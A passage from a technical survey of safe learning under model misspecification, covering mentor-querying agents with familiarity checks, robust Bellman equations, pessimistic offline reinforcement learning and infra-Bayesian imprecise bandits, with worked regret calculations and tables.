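For an infinite class, the finite approximation adds no more error than before, because it has to approximate the best policy in Π rather than the mentor.

The limit of L·r on the cost of a wrong action still holds. It requires only that the stored answers come from the mentor and that local generalization holds for the mentor, and neither depends on Π. The regret bound becomes

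regret ≤ L · r · (2 ln N / p² + D).

The agent makes about pT queries at random, with or without realizability. The familiarity check triggers the others. Some of these happen when the proposal was wrong, and they can't outnumber the wrong proposals, so misspecification adds at most D of them. The rest happen when the proposal was right. Any two of these with the same mentor action are more than r apart, since otherwise the earlier one would have made the later one familiar, so a bounded region holds only about 1/rⁿ of them per action, whatever the class. Misspecification therefore adds at most D queries in total.

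So the guarantee weakens only linearly in D, with an extra regret of L·r·D. Since r shrinks as T grows, total regret still goes to zero as long as D stays far below 1/r = T^(2/(2n+1)). The table gives this limit for T = 100 million.

| Dimension n | Radius r | Random queries | Limit on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000046 | 4.6 million | 215,000 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 27 million | 193 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 65 million | 6 |

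In three dimensions, 193 disagreements is about two steps in a million. If the class is wrong at a fixed rate ε, the number of disagreements D grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the limit in every dimension. A smaller radius r raises the limit a little, but the query rate goes to zero only if r is well above T^(−1/n). This argument therefore can't cover more than about T^(1/n) disagreements, or 464 for n = 3.

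These figures are for two actions. With more than two, Plaut and colleagues run one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy learns whether the mentor would take that action. If the best policy proposes one action and the mentor takes another, the disagreement affects only the copies for those two actions, so it counts at most twice.

The agent can lose about L·r·D, so the extra term is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose Π contains a single policy, which always takes action a. The mentor takes a at one input but takes b at another input just under r away, where a's payoff is L·r lower than b's. Once the agent has stored the first input, it treats the second as familiar and takes a there except when it queries at random. With n = 3, L = 0.1 and T = 100 million, the probability of a catastrophe is about 7% after 190 visits to the second input and about 32% after 1,000 visits.

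### Disagreements that become queries

In that example, every disagreement happens right next to an input where the mentor takes the proposed action. Elsewhere, a disagreement leads to a query instead. If the agent proposes action a deep inside a region where the mentor always takes action b, it has no stored query with answer a within r, so it asks. The mentor answers b, so there is still no stored query with answer a nearby, and the agent will ask again the next time it proposes a there.

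Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the mentor brakes whenever x exceeds 0.5. The nearest policy in the class brakes only above 0.501, so it disagrees with the mentor about 100,000 times in 100 million steps. With L = 0.1 and the radius r for n = 1, the general bound on the extra regret is 0.046. But the agent can wrongly keep driving only when x is within r of 0.5, which happens about 464 times, and the total loss is at most 0.0002. The agent queries the mentor in nearly all the other disagreements.

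In the example of enumeration on the numbers 1 to 100, the learner settled on the wrong rule and never asked again. This agent never stops asking, because about 0.1% of steps will always need the mentor. The safety guarantee still holds, but the agent never becomes self-sufficient as promised. Zhang and Chaudhuri's lower bounds for exceptions involve a similar trade-off between mistakes and endless abstentions.

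In general, the share of inputs within r of the mentor's decision boundary is proportional to r, and each such input adds up to L·r to the loss, so the total loss is of order L·r²·T. With the radius used by Plaut and colleagues, this total vanishes in one dimension (n = 1) but grows with T in two or more.

For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no policy class. It divides the line into short intervals, queries the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer throughout that interval. After using an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in half and queries again where necessary. If the mentor's action is constant on each of K segments and the intervals start with length 1/g, the regret is at most 2LKT/g². The number of queries is at most g times the width of the input range plus four.

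For T = 100 million, g = 1 million and inputs between 0 and 1, this gives at most 5 million queries and a regret of at most 0.0002·L·K. The algorithm does not need to know K. If the mentor's policy is more complicated than expected, the regret bound rises in proportion, but the mentor cannot fall outside a policy class. The impossibility theorem still applies, because the number of segments grows with T in the theorem's setting.

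### From survival to reward

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in an MDP with infinitely many states and no resets. Kosoy's delegating agent also handles traps, but only with finitely many states and hypotheses.

Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. Suppose one action leads to a state called Heaven and another to a state called Hell, with no way to leave either. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent earns less reward than the mentor on every later step. Some earlier definitions compare the mentor and agent only on states that the agent visits. Under those definitions, the agent incurs no regret while in Hell, because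 no action there changes its reward.

The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. *From full feedback to occasional queries.* Start with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step, and give it only a random sample of about k of the T steps. If it makes at most R(k) mistakes on the sample, it makes at most (T/k)·R(k) on average over the whole run.
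2. *From few mistakes to little danger.* Add the familiarity check with radius r. The catastrophe regret is at most L·r times the number of mistakes, and the check adds on the order of 1/rⁿ queries.
3. *From little danger to high reward.* Leave the algorithm unchanged. Its reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret.

Plaut and colleagues pick any set of states and treat the probability of landing in that set on the next step as a payoff. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its catastrophe bound holds for all such choices at once. So at every step, the agent's and the mentor's probabilities of being in any given set of states differ by at most the catastrophe regret. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss on each step is also at most the catastrophe regret. The argument requires local generalization for the transitions, so that copying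 the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly.

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). For n = 3 and T = 100 million, k is 10 million and r is 0.01. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class of Littlestone dimension d, the learner makes at most d mistakes on the sample and 10d overall. The catastrophe regret is at most 0.1·d·L, and the lost reward is at most about 10 million·d·L out of a possible 100 million. In general, the lost reward and the number of queries grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, so their averages per step go to zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large.

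### Why √T regret is too large

Without realizability, the natural replacement for the bound of d mistakes is an agnostic regret bound, which grows like √T. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a standard conversion that turns a learner with at most M mistakes in the realizable case into one with regret of about √(MT). *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) greatly reduces the memory such conversions need, but the regret is still of order √(TM ln T). *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) restates the known result that the dependence on √T is unavoidable in the worst case.

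Plaut and colleagues note that bounds of this kind are not good enough for their last reduction, and this is why they assume realizability. Substituting R(k) = √k shows how far off they are. The catastrophe regret becomes

L · r · (T/k) · √k = L · T^((2n−1)/(4n+4)).

The exponent is positive for every n, so the bound grows with T. For n = 3 and T = 100 million, the bound is 316·L, compared with 0.1·L in the realizable case with d = 1. Once multiplied by T, the bound does not constrain reward.

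Changing the parameters helps only in one dimension (n = 1). The agent cannot query more than T times, and r must stay above about T^(−1/n), so L·r·T/√k is at least of order L·T^(1/2−1/n). As T grows, this lower bound does not shrink for n = 2, and it grows like T^(1/6) for n = 3.

But √k is the right rate only when the best policy errs often. If it errs rarely, a bound that scales with its errors is much better, and Plaut and colleagues quote one in an appendix. A standard forecasting algorithm, which weights policies much as Hedge does, makes an expected number of mistakes of at most

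1.58 · (mistakes of the best policy + ln N),

where 1.58 is e/(e−1). They use it only to prove a realizable bound, in which the best policy makes almost no mistakes.

If we keep the errors of the best policy, it disagrees with the mentor about D·k/T times on the sampled steps. Multiplying by T/k as in the first reduction gives

total mistakes ≤ 1.58 · (D + (T/k) · ln N).

The extra catastrophe regret is at most 1.58·L·r·D, and the extra loss of reward is at most about T times that. Both guarantees therefore still hold if D is far below 1/r = T^(1/(n+1)), which is 100 for n = 3 and T = 100 million. This extension is not in Plaut and colleagues' paper, but it requires no new algorithm because the complete algorithm in the paper already uses this forecaster.

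The factor of 1.58 would be a drawback in ordinary agnostic learning, because 1.58·D mistakes would mean a regret of 0.58·D against the best policy, which grows linearly if D does. Here the learner is compared with the mentor, so all D disagreements count as mistakes, and the factor changes only the constant.

In an MDP, D counts disagreements on the states the agent visits, and recordings of the mentor may not include those states. The reductions limit how far the agent's states drift from the mentor's, but that limit depends on D, so recordings alone are not enough to show that D is small.

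The agent can estimate it from the random queries, which are a fair sample of the agent's own path. In the example above, they cover one step in ten, so 100 disagreements over the run would appear as about ten among the random queries. But the estimate becomes available only as the run proceeds, after some of the mistakes have already happened.

### A wrong measure of similarity

The agent can also be wrong about which situations are alike. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, comparing spots by size alone would treat two very different cases as similar. The agent needs correct distances from the current state to its stored queries, though it doesn't need to know L or have an explicit map of the input space.

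Some errors in these distances are harmless. If the measure is off by at most a factor of ten, the agent behaves as if L were ten times larger, and its regret still goes to zero. An error that does not shrink with distance is much worse. Suppose copying the mentor's action from a state at measured distance s can cost up to L·s + b. Each mistake then costs up to L·r + b, and the bound on catastrophe regret becomes

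(L · r + b) · (number of mistakes).

In one example, n = 3, L = 1, d = 1, b = 0.01, and the mentor's policy is in the class. For T = 10⁸, the agent makes at most 10 mistakes, and b raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.2. For T = 10¹⁶, it makes at most 100 mistakes at a radius of 0.0001. Without b the bound would fall to 0.01, but b raises it to 1.01, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is worse for the longer run because the agent relies on a smaller radius to offset its additional mistakes, and b does not shrink with the radius.

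The two kinds of misspecification multiply in the bound, which gains a term of order b·D if the best policy also disagrees with the mentor D times. In the worst case, the class and the similarity measure are wrong at the same state. The agent then proposes a fatal action, and the action passes the familiarity check because the mentor took it in a state that only looks similar.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs exact distances. They compare this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and note that building one is an open problem. For future work, they suggest a more realistic model of detection and a weaker form of local generalization. They also regard knowledge of the policy class as a limiting assumption that later work could relax. Starting with recorded data could reduce the number of queries, since the agent would not have to cover the whole state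 space by asking.

Some experimental evidence suggests that imperfect detection is still useful. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tests several rules for when to ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which trained agents are known to pursue the wrong goal when conditions change. Asking consistently improved performance, but the experiment provides no guarantee.

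A mentor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies this case as a bandit problem with two actions and unbounded rewards, where a single action can cause irreparable damage.

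## Robust decision processes and hypotheses that are sets

The agents in the earlier sections run into problems because each of their exact hypotheses is slightly wrong. If a hypothesis is instead a set of possible environments, the true environment only has to be in the set. This makes realizability much easier to satisfy, but a wider set gives weaker guarantees, and the agent's added caution brings back much of the loss that misspecification caused.

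### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP gives each state–action pair a set of probability distributions over next states, called an uncertainty set, instead of the single distribution in an ordinary MDP. Each time the agent takes that action in that state, an adversary picks one distribution from the set. The value of a policy is the lowest expected total reward that the adversary can cause, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value.

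Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, show that the agent can find this policy by working backwards from the last step. Let P(s, a) be the uncertainty set, r(s, a, s′) the reward, and Vₜ(s) the worst-case value of everything from step t onwards. Then

Vₜ(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

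where the sum runs over next states s′. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with an extra minimum in it.

The equation relies on rectangularity, which means the adversary's choice for one state–action pair at one time does not restrict its other choices. Suppose an agent passes two gates and earns 1 for each gate that is open. The first is open with probability θ and the second with probability 1 − θ, where θ is unknown. The agent earns 1 on average whatever θ is. But a rectangular adversary can use θ = 0 at the first gate and θ = 1 at the second, so the robust value is 0. Rectangularity makes the set larger than it needs to be, so the computed value can be far too low.

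If the true next-state distribution lies in the uncertainty set at every step, the policy still earns at least its computed worst-case value on average, because the true environment is one of the options the adversary had. The true environment doesn't even have to be an MDP on the agent's states, because Iyengar lets the adversary's choice depend on the whole history. A wide enough set would cover the control delay in Ross and Bagnell's helicopter, which no model in their class could represent.

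The adversary could instead be required to use the same distribution every time the agent returns to a state–action pair. Nilim and El Ghaoui find this version attractive for statistical reasons but apparently hard to solve, so they use an adversary that can change the distribution between visits as a safe approximation. Iyengar proves that the two adversaries lower the agent's return by the same amount when rewards are discounted and the policy depends only on the current state.

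The inner minimum is often easy to compute. Take the set of all distributions p whose KL divergence from an estimate q is at most t, and let v(s′) be the reward plus the future value on reaching s′. The lowest expected value of v over this set is

max over γ > 0 of −γt − γ ln( Σ q(s′) e^(−v(s′)/γ) ),

which is a search over a single number γ. Nilim and El Ghaoui solve it by bisection and conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost".

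The direction of the divergence determines whether the set protects against a disaster that has never appeared in the data. If the estimate q assigns ruin a probability of zero, so does every distribution in the set, however large t is, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. With the arguments reversed, the set contains distributions with every ruin probability up to 1 − e^(−t), so it does protect against an unseen disaster. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe sets of both kinds.

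### An agent that keeps asking

Suppose an agent faces episodes of 100 steps. On each step it can act, which earns 1 but carries an estimated ruin chance of 0.001, or ask a mentor, which earns 0.9 safely. After ruin it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Always acting is worth

(1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) / 0.001 ≈ 95.2,

and always asking is worth 90. If the ruin chance may be off by 0.002, the worst case is 0.003, for which always acting is worth only 86.5. An agent that had to choose between the two would now ask.

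The robust Bellman equation also allows a policy that asks on some steps and acts on others. Let q be the highest ruin chance in the set and V the worst-case value of the steps after this one. Acting is worth 1 + (1 − q)V and asking is worth 0.9 + V, so the agent asks when qV exceeds 0.1. For q = 0.003, it asks while V is above 33.3, which covers the first 64 steps. It acts on the last 36, when ruin would forfeit less value. The worst-case value of this policy is 91.8.

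The outcome over many episodes depends on where the 0.002 came from. Iyengar builds the sets from data. For each state–action pair, the set contains the distributions whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is at most x/(2n), where n is the number of observations and x is a quantile of a chi-squared distribution. With two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, x is 3.84. If the observed ruin frequency stays at 0.001, this formula gives the following results.

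| Observations | Highest ruin chance in the set | Steps per episode on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,480 | 0.00300 | 64 |
| 148,000 | 0.00117 | 9 |
| 14,800,000 | 0.00102 | 0 |

So if the uncertainty is statistical, the agent eventually stops asking. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) similarly uses an observed history to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. This confidence region is meaningful only if the environment is an MDP on the states the agent records, because otherwise those parameters don't exist.

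Suppose it isn't, because the states leave out whether the road is icy. The ruin chance is 0.003 in icy episodes, which are a fifth of the total, and 0.0005 in the others, so the average is 0.001. With more data, the confidence set closes in on 0.001, which is wrong in every episode. To keep a floor that holds in icy episodes, the agent has to keep 0.003 in the set permanently, so it will always ask the mentor on the first 64 steps of every episode. Even if the mentor can see the ice, the agent can't learn when it would be safe to stop asking, because its states don't represent ice.

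This caution cuts the chance of ruin in icy episodes from 26% to 10%. But over all episodes the agent earns less on average, 93.0 compared with 95.4 for an agent that always acts.

In longer episodes, the agent needs a smaller error bound to avoid asking. If an action is safe and its estimated chance of ruin is zero, but the estimate might be off by ε, the agent still asks whenever the remaining value exceeds 0.1/ε. To act on all N steps without asking, it needs an ε of roughly 0.1/N or less, which is one in 100,000 for 10,000 steps. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, misspecification adds at most one query for each step on which the best policy in the class is wrong, whereas this agent asks wherever the set is too wide, even if the estimate is exactly right.

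### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same idea. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a class of value functions rather than a set of transition probabilities. Each function f in the class gives a value for every state and action. *OPRIDE* (2026), which uses the method as a component for learning from preferences, restates the steps:

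1. For each policy π, measure how badly each f violates the Bellman equation on the data. The violation is the gap between f(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value that f gives to the next state under π.
2. Keep the functions whose average squared violation is below a threshold. These form the version space of π.
3. Score π by the lowest value that any function in its version space gives to the starting state.
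4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Random transitions make the squared gap large even for the correct function, so the method has to subtract the part caused by randomness. It can if the class satisfies Bellman closedness, meaning that applying the one-step update to any function in the class gives a function in the class.

A more common approach subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the value at every state and action. Xie and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can rule out good policies. Their method takes the worst case only once, at the starting state, over functions that must be consistent from one step to the next. This resembles assuming one unknown θ for both gates instead of taking a separate worst case at each gate.

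If no function in the class satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, the threshold must allow for the remaining error. A threshold that covers only sampling error shrinks as data accumulate and eventually excludes even the best function. The version space of some policies may then be empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so step 4 would choose one of these policies, whose values the class cannot represent.

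A short calculation shows what it costs to widen the threshold. Ignore sampling error, keep Bellman closedness, and suppose that for every policy some function in the class has a root-mean-square violation of at most ε, both on the data and on the states and actions that the policy visits. Set the threshold to ε², so that this function always stays in the version space. With discount factor γ, a function that violates the Bellman equation by ε on the policy's own path misjudges the policy's total value by at most ε/(1−γ). Therefore

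score of π ≤ true value of π + ε/(1−γ).

The score could also be too low for a good policy. Let R be the largest ratio between how often some reference policy visits a state–action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Every function in the reference policy's version space has a violation of at most ε on the data, and so at most √R · ε on the reference policy's path. The reference policy's score is therefore at most √R · ε/(1−γ) below its true value. Since the chosen policy has at least as high a score, its true value is at most

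(1 + √R) · ε/(1−γ)

below that of the reference policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.2 for R = 1 and 1.1 for R = 100, out of a possible total of 10. More data do not reduce it.

The bound for Ross and Bagnell's Batch method also contained the ratio for the agent's new policy, which can be enormous. Pessimism removes that ratio because the version space of a policy that leaves the data contains functions that give the policy a low score. The guarantee weakens gradually as ε grows, but part of its assumption cannot be tested. The assumption requires a function that is nearly correct on the states each policy would visit, and the dataset may contain none of those states.

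### Describing only part of the environment

The uncertainty sets so far are balls around a single estimate. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, in which hypotheses can be sets of distributions, allows more flexible sets. A hypothesis can specify some features of the environment and leave others entirely open, and the learner has to find out which of these partial descriptions are true. Kosoy calls this setting quasi-realizable, because some hypothesis in the class is true but need not be complete.

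In a simple example, an agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and receives a fixed reward r(x), also between 0 and 1.

In the realizable version, r is a polynomial of degree at most d. The agent can try d + 1 numbers, work out the polynomial, and choose its maximum. In the agnostic version, r can be any function and the agent must still find the best x, which is impossible because the values of r at the numbers it has tried don't restrict its values elsewhere.

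In the quasi-realizable version, each hypothesis is a polynomial f of degree at most d, and it is true if r(x) ≥ f(x) for every x. The agent only needs to earn as much as the highest maximum of any true hypothesis. It can repeatedly find the lower bound with the highest maximum among those that fit the rewards so far, and try the x where that bound is highest.

With straight lines (d = 1), this takes two tries. The agent first considers the constant line at 1, for which every x is equally good, and tries x = 0. Suppose the reward is 0.3. The most optimistic line now rises to 1 at x = 1, so the agent tries x = 1 and gets 0.5. No line that fits both rewards goes above 0.5, so the agent can keep choosing x = 1. If r has a narrow spike of 0.9 at x = 0.37, the agent never finds it, but no true straight-line bound could have guaranteed that reward.

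For higher degrees, fast convergence seems plausible, but this argument does not give a rate. In many dimensions, lower bounds on reward can be very hard to learn. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, warns that hypotheses defined by inequalities often lead to poor regret bounds. For example, let the arms be the six million nearly orthogonal unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions from the section on agnostic KWIK learning, any two of which have a dot product of at most 1/4. Each hypothesis picks one of these vectors, v, and requires the reward for arm x to be at least v·x. The true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 1 on its own vector, but the adversary can give exactly 1/4 on all the others. Each wrong choice rules out only one hypothesis, so the agent loses 3/4 per round for about three million rounds on average. If the reward had to equal v·x, 1,000 rounds would be enough to find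 v.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

Kosoy's bandit setting replaces the single reward distribution of each arm with a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions over outcomes. The adversary first fixes a true hypothesis h\*, which assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution in h\*(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary can use the whole history when choosing. The learner knows how outcomes translate into rewards.

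Under h\*, each arm has a worst-case expected reward. Let V\* be the highest of these. Regret over T rounds is

T · V\* − expected total reward.

This benchmark is weaker than the usual one, the best arm for the environment as it actually behaved. The weaker benchmark is needed because the usual one can be unreachable. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must be exponential in the episode length.

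The main positive results in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* concern hypotheses defined by linear equations. Each hypothesis restricts the outcome probabilities to a flat surface that cuts through the space of all distributions. Regret is at most of order √T, and at most of order ln T when there is a clear gap between the best option and the rest. The constants depend on the dimension of the class and on the angle of the cut, because when the angle is shallow, a tiny error in the surface's position can greatly change which distributions are allowed.

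None of these bounds contains a term like εT, even though the environment may behave in ways that no single model in the class predicts. The bounds require the environment's behavior to satisfy the constraints of some hypothesis in every round.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an algorithm that shows how such a learner works. It uses an ellipsoid to record the combinations of arm and average outcome observed so far.

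1. Score each arm by its worst-case reward, but add a penalty to any outcome that doesn't resemble earlier ones, so that unfamiliar bad outcomes count for less.
2. Play the arm with the highest score repeatedly, and track the average outcome.
3. Once the average outcome departs far enough from the record, add it to the record and return to step 1.

If an arm yields less reward than expected, the adversary must be using outcomes the learner has not seen. The learner then adds them to its record, and each addition at least doubles a determinant that measures the record's size, so there can be only about ln T additions. The learner loses at most about √T in reward for each addition. These bounds hold even though the learner never learns what the adversary could have done but didn't.

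### Predicting well enough to act

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to general decisions, including whole policies for an episode. Their algorithm combines a predictor with a rule for choosing actions.

The predictor needs a safeguard that an ordinary one does not. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the actual reward is 0.8, and the predictor keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so it has no error by that standard, but the agent keeps expecting more reward than it gets.

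Appel and Kosoy solve this with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray outside its set. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate reward. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. A bettor that kept profiting would eventually hold more than this total, so the forecasts can't be badly wrong or too optimistic for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 1%, the total squared Hellinger error is at most ln(200,000) ≈ 12.2, however long the run. The total overestimate of reward is at most about 470 over 10,000 rounds.

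Regret also depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly the reward an agent must give up in a round when it can't yet tell the remaining hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can grow no faster than some power of T with exponent less than 1 if this coefficient shrinks like a power of the prediction error and a good enough predictor exists. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of that error.

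For linear robust bandits, their bound improves the dependence on the dimension of the class from quadratic to linear. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of N steps, where total reward is at most about 1 per episode, regret is of order

N · √(S³AT),

up to logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With ten states and two actions, the new bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and putting rewards on the same scale.

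The proof for robust MDPs uses very incomplete hypotheses. Each hypothesis contains a recommended action for every state and a lower bound on the expected value of taking it, counting both the reward and the next state. It doesn't restrict what other actions do. Every robust MDP in the class can be replaced by a hypothesis of this kind, and an agent with low regret against the replacement also has low regret against the original. So the agent can do well without learning most of the environment.

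### Where the misspecification error goes

Using sets of distributions as hypotheses can move the εT term from the regret bound into the benchmark. Suppose the truth is always within a Hellinger distance ε of some model in a class of exact models, and we widen each model to include every distribution within ε of it. The truth now satisfies one of the widened hypotheses, so the regret bound for the widened class has no εT term. However, for rewards between 0 and 1, the guaranteed value of each widened hypothesis is up to √2 · ε per round lower than the original model's value, so the agent's regret is smaller partly because the benchmark is lower. For ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the benchmark can fall by 141.

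Appel and Kosoy use the same widening in a proof to cover an infinite class with finitely many sets. This adds at most 8Tε² (8 for the same numbers) to the bound on total squared prediction error.

Sets are more useful when the error is uneven. Appel and Kosoy object to bounds with an εT term mainly because such bounds usually require the model to be accurate everywhere, while realistic models often fail outside certain regions. Suppose a driving model is accurate on paved roads and useless off them. Its uniform error is close to 1, so a bound proportional to ε guarantees nothing. A set-valued hypothesis can assign a narrow set of distributions to each situation on the road and the set of all distributions to each situation off it. A policy that stays on the road then keeps nearly its full guaranteed value.

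People are another case where a complete model is unrealistic. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can model the people around it only as a set of possible behaviors, which may depend on how the robot has treated them. Kosoy and Pathak add a more fundamental difficulty, which arises when two learners each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it. If it does, at least one learner faces an opponent it has ruled out.

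### A low benchmark

The weaker benchmark has a drawback. Suppose the only true hypothesis guarantees 0.5 on arm A and 0.2 on arm B, but A actually yields 0.5 and B yields 0.9. An agent that always chooses A has zero regret against this benchmark but misses almost half the available reward.

Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and low regret against the whole class means that the agent does about as well as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also contains a true hypothesis that guarantees 0.9 on B, the agent has to earn about 0.9. A richer class therefore raises the benchmark, but it also takes longer to learn. If nothing in the class describes the regularity that makes B good, the agent may never discover it. That loss is acceptable when the alternative is no guarantee at all, as in the polynomial example.

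### The cost of planning

A robust agent also has to compute its worst case. In a robust MDP with known rectangular sets, this adds little computation to ordinary planning if the sets have a convenient convex shape, such as the KL sets above. Iyengar notes that the problem is NP-complete in general.

Learning the sets is harder. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in robust MDPs. A retrospective, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, describes the earlier bandit work as a test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs impossible amounts of data. The work found that it does not, but there was still no efficient algorithm at that point.

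Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time algorithm for linear constraints when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. But the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, which is the natural shape for probabilities, or if the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner would not be enough.

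### Choosing the radius

Someone has to decide how wide the sets should be. Data can show that a set is too narrow, but not that it is wide enough for situations that have not come up.

A radius that is slightly too small does limited harm. Suppose the agent in the 100-step example uses a radius of 0.002, but the true chance of ruin is 0.004, above the maximum of 0.003 that this radius allows. The agent still asks the mentor for help during 64 steps and acts on its own during the other 36, and its expected reward is 91.2, which is 0.6 below the floor it computed. In general, if the true distribution is ε away from the estimate in variation distance and the radius is ρ < ε, some distribution in the set is within ε − ρ of the truth. By the simulation lemma, the expected reward can fall below the computed floor by at most N(ε − ρ) times the largest possible total reward. The shortfall in the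 example is much smaller than this bound.

A learner that minimizes regret can also work without a single chosen radius, as some of the linear bandit algorithms do when ε is unknown. The class can include ten versions of each model, each with a different radius. Low regret then means that the learner does about as well as the narrowest true version guarantees. For 1,000 models, the limit on the total squared prediction error rises only from 12.2 to 14.5, although the decision-estimation coefficient may also increase.

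This doesn't help when ruin is permanent. The bandit algorithms are optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so they start with the most favorable ones. In the 100-step example, such a learner would begin with the narrowest set, act on every step, and widen the set after seeing ruin more often than expected. That is acceptable if each episode starts afresh. A robust agent that can't start over needs a large enough radius from the start, just as a Bayesian agent like Cohen and Hutter's has to set its degree of pessimism in advance.
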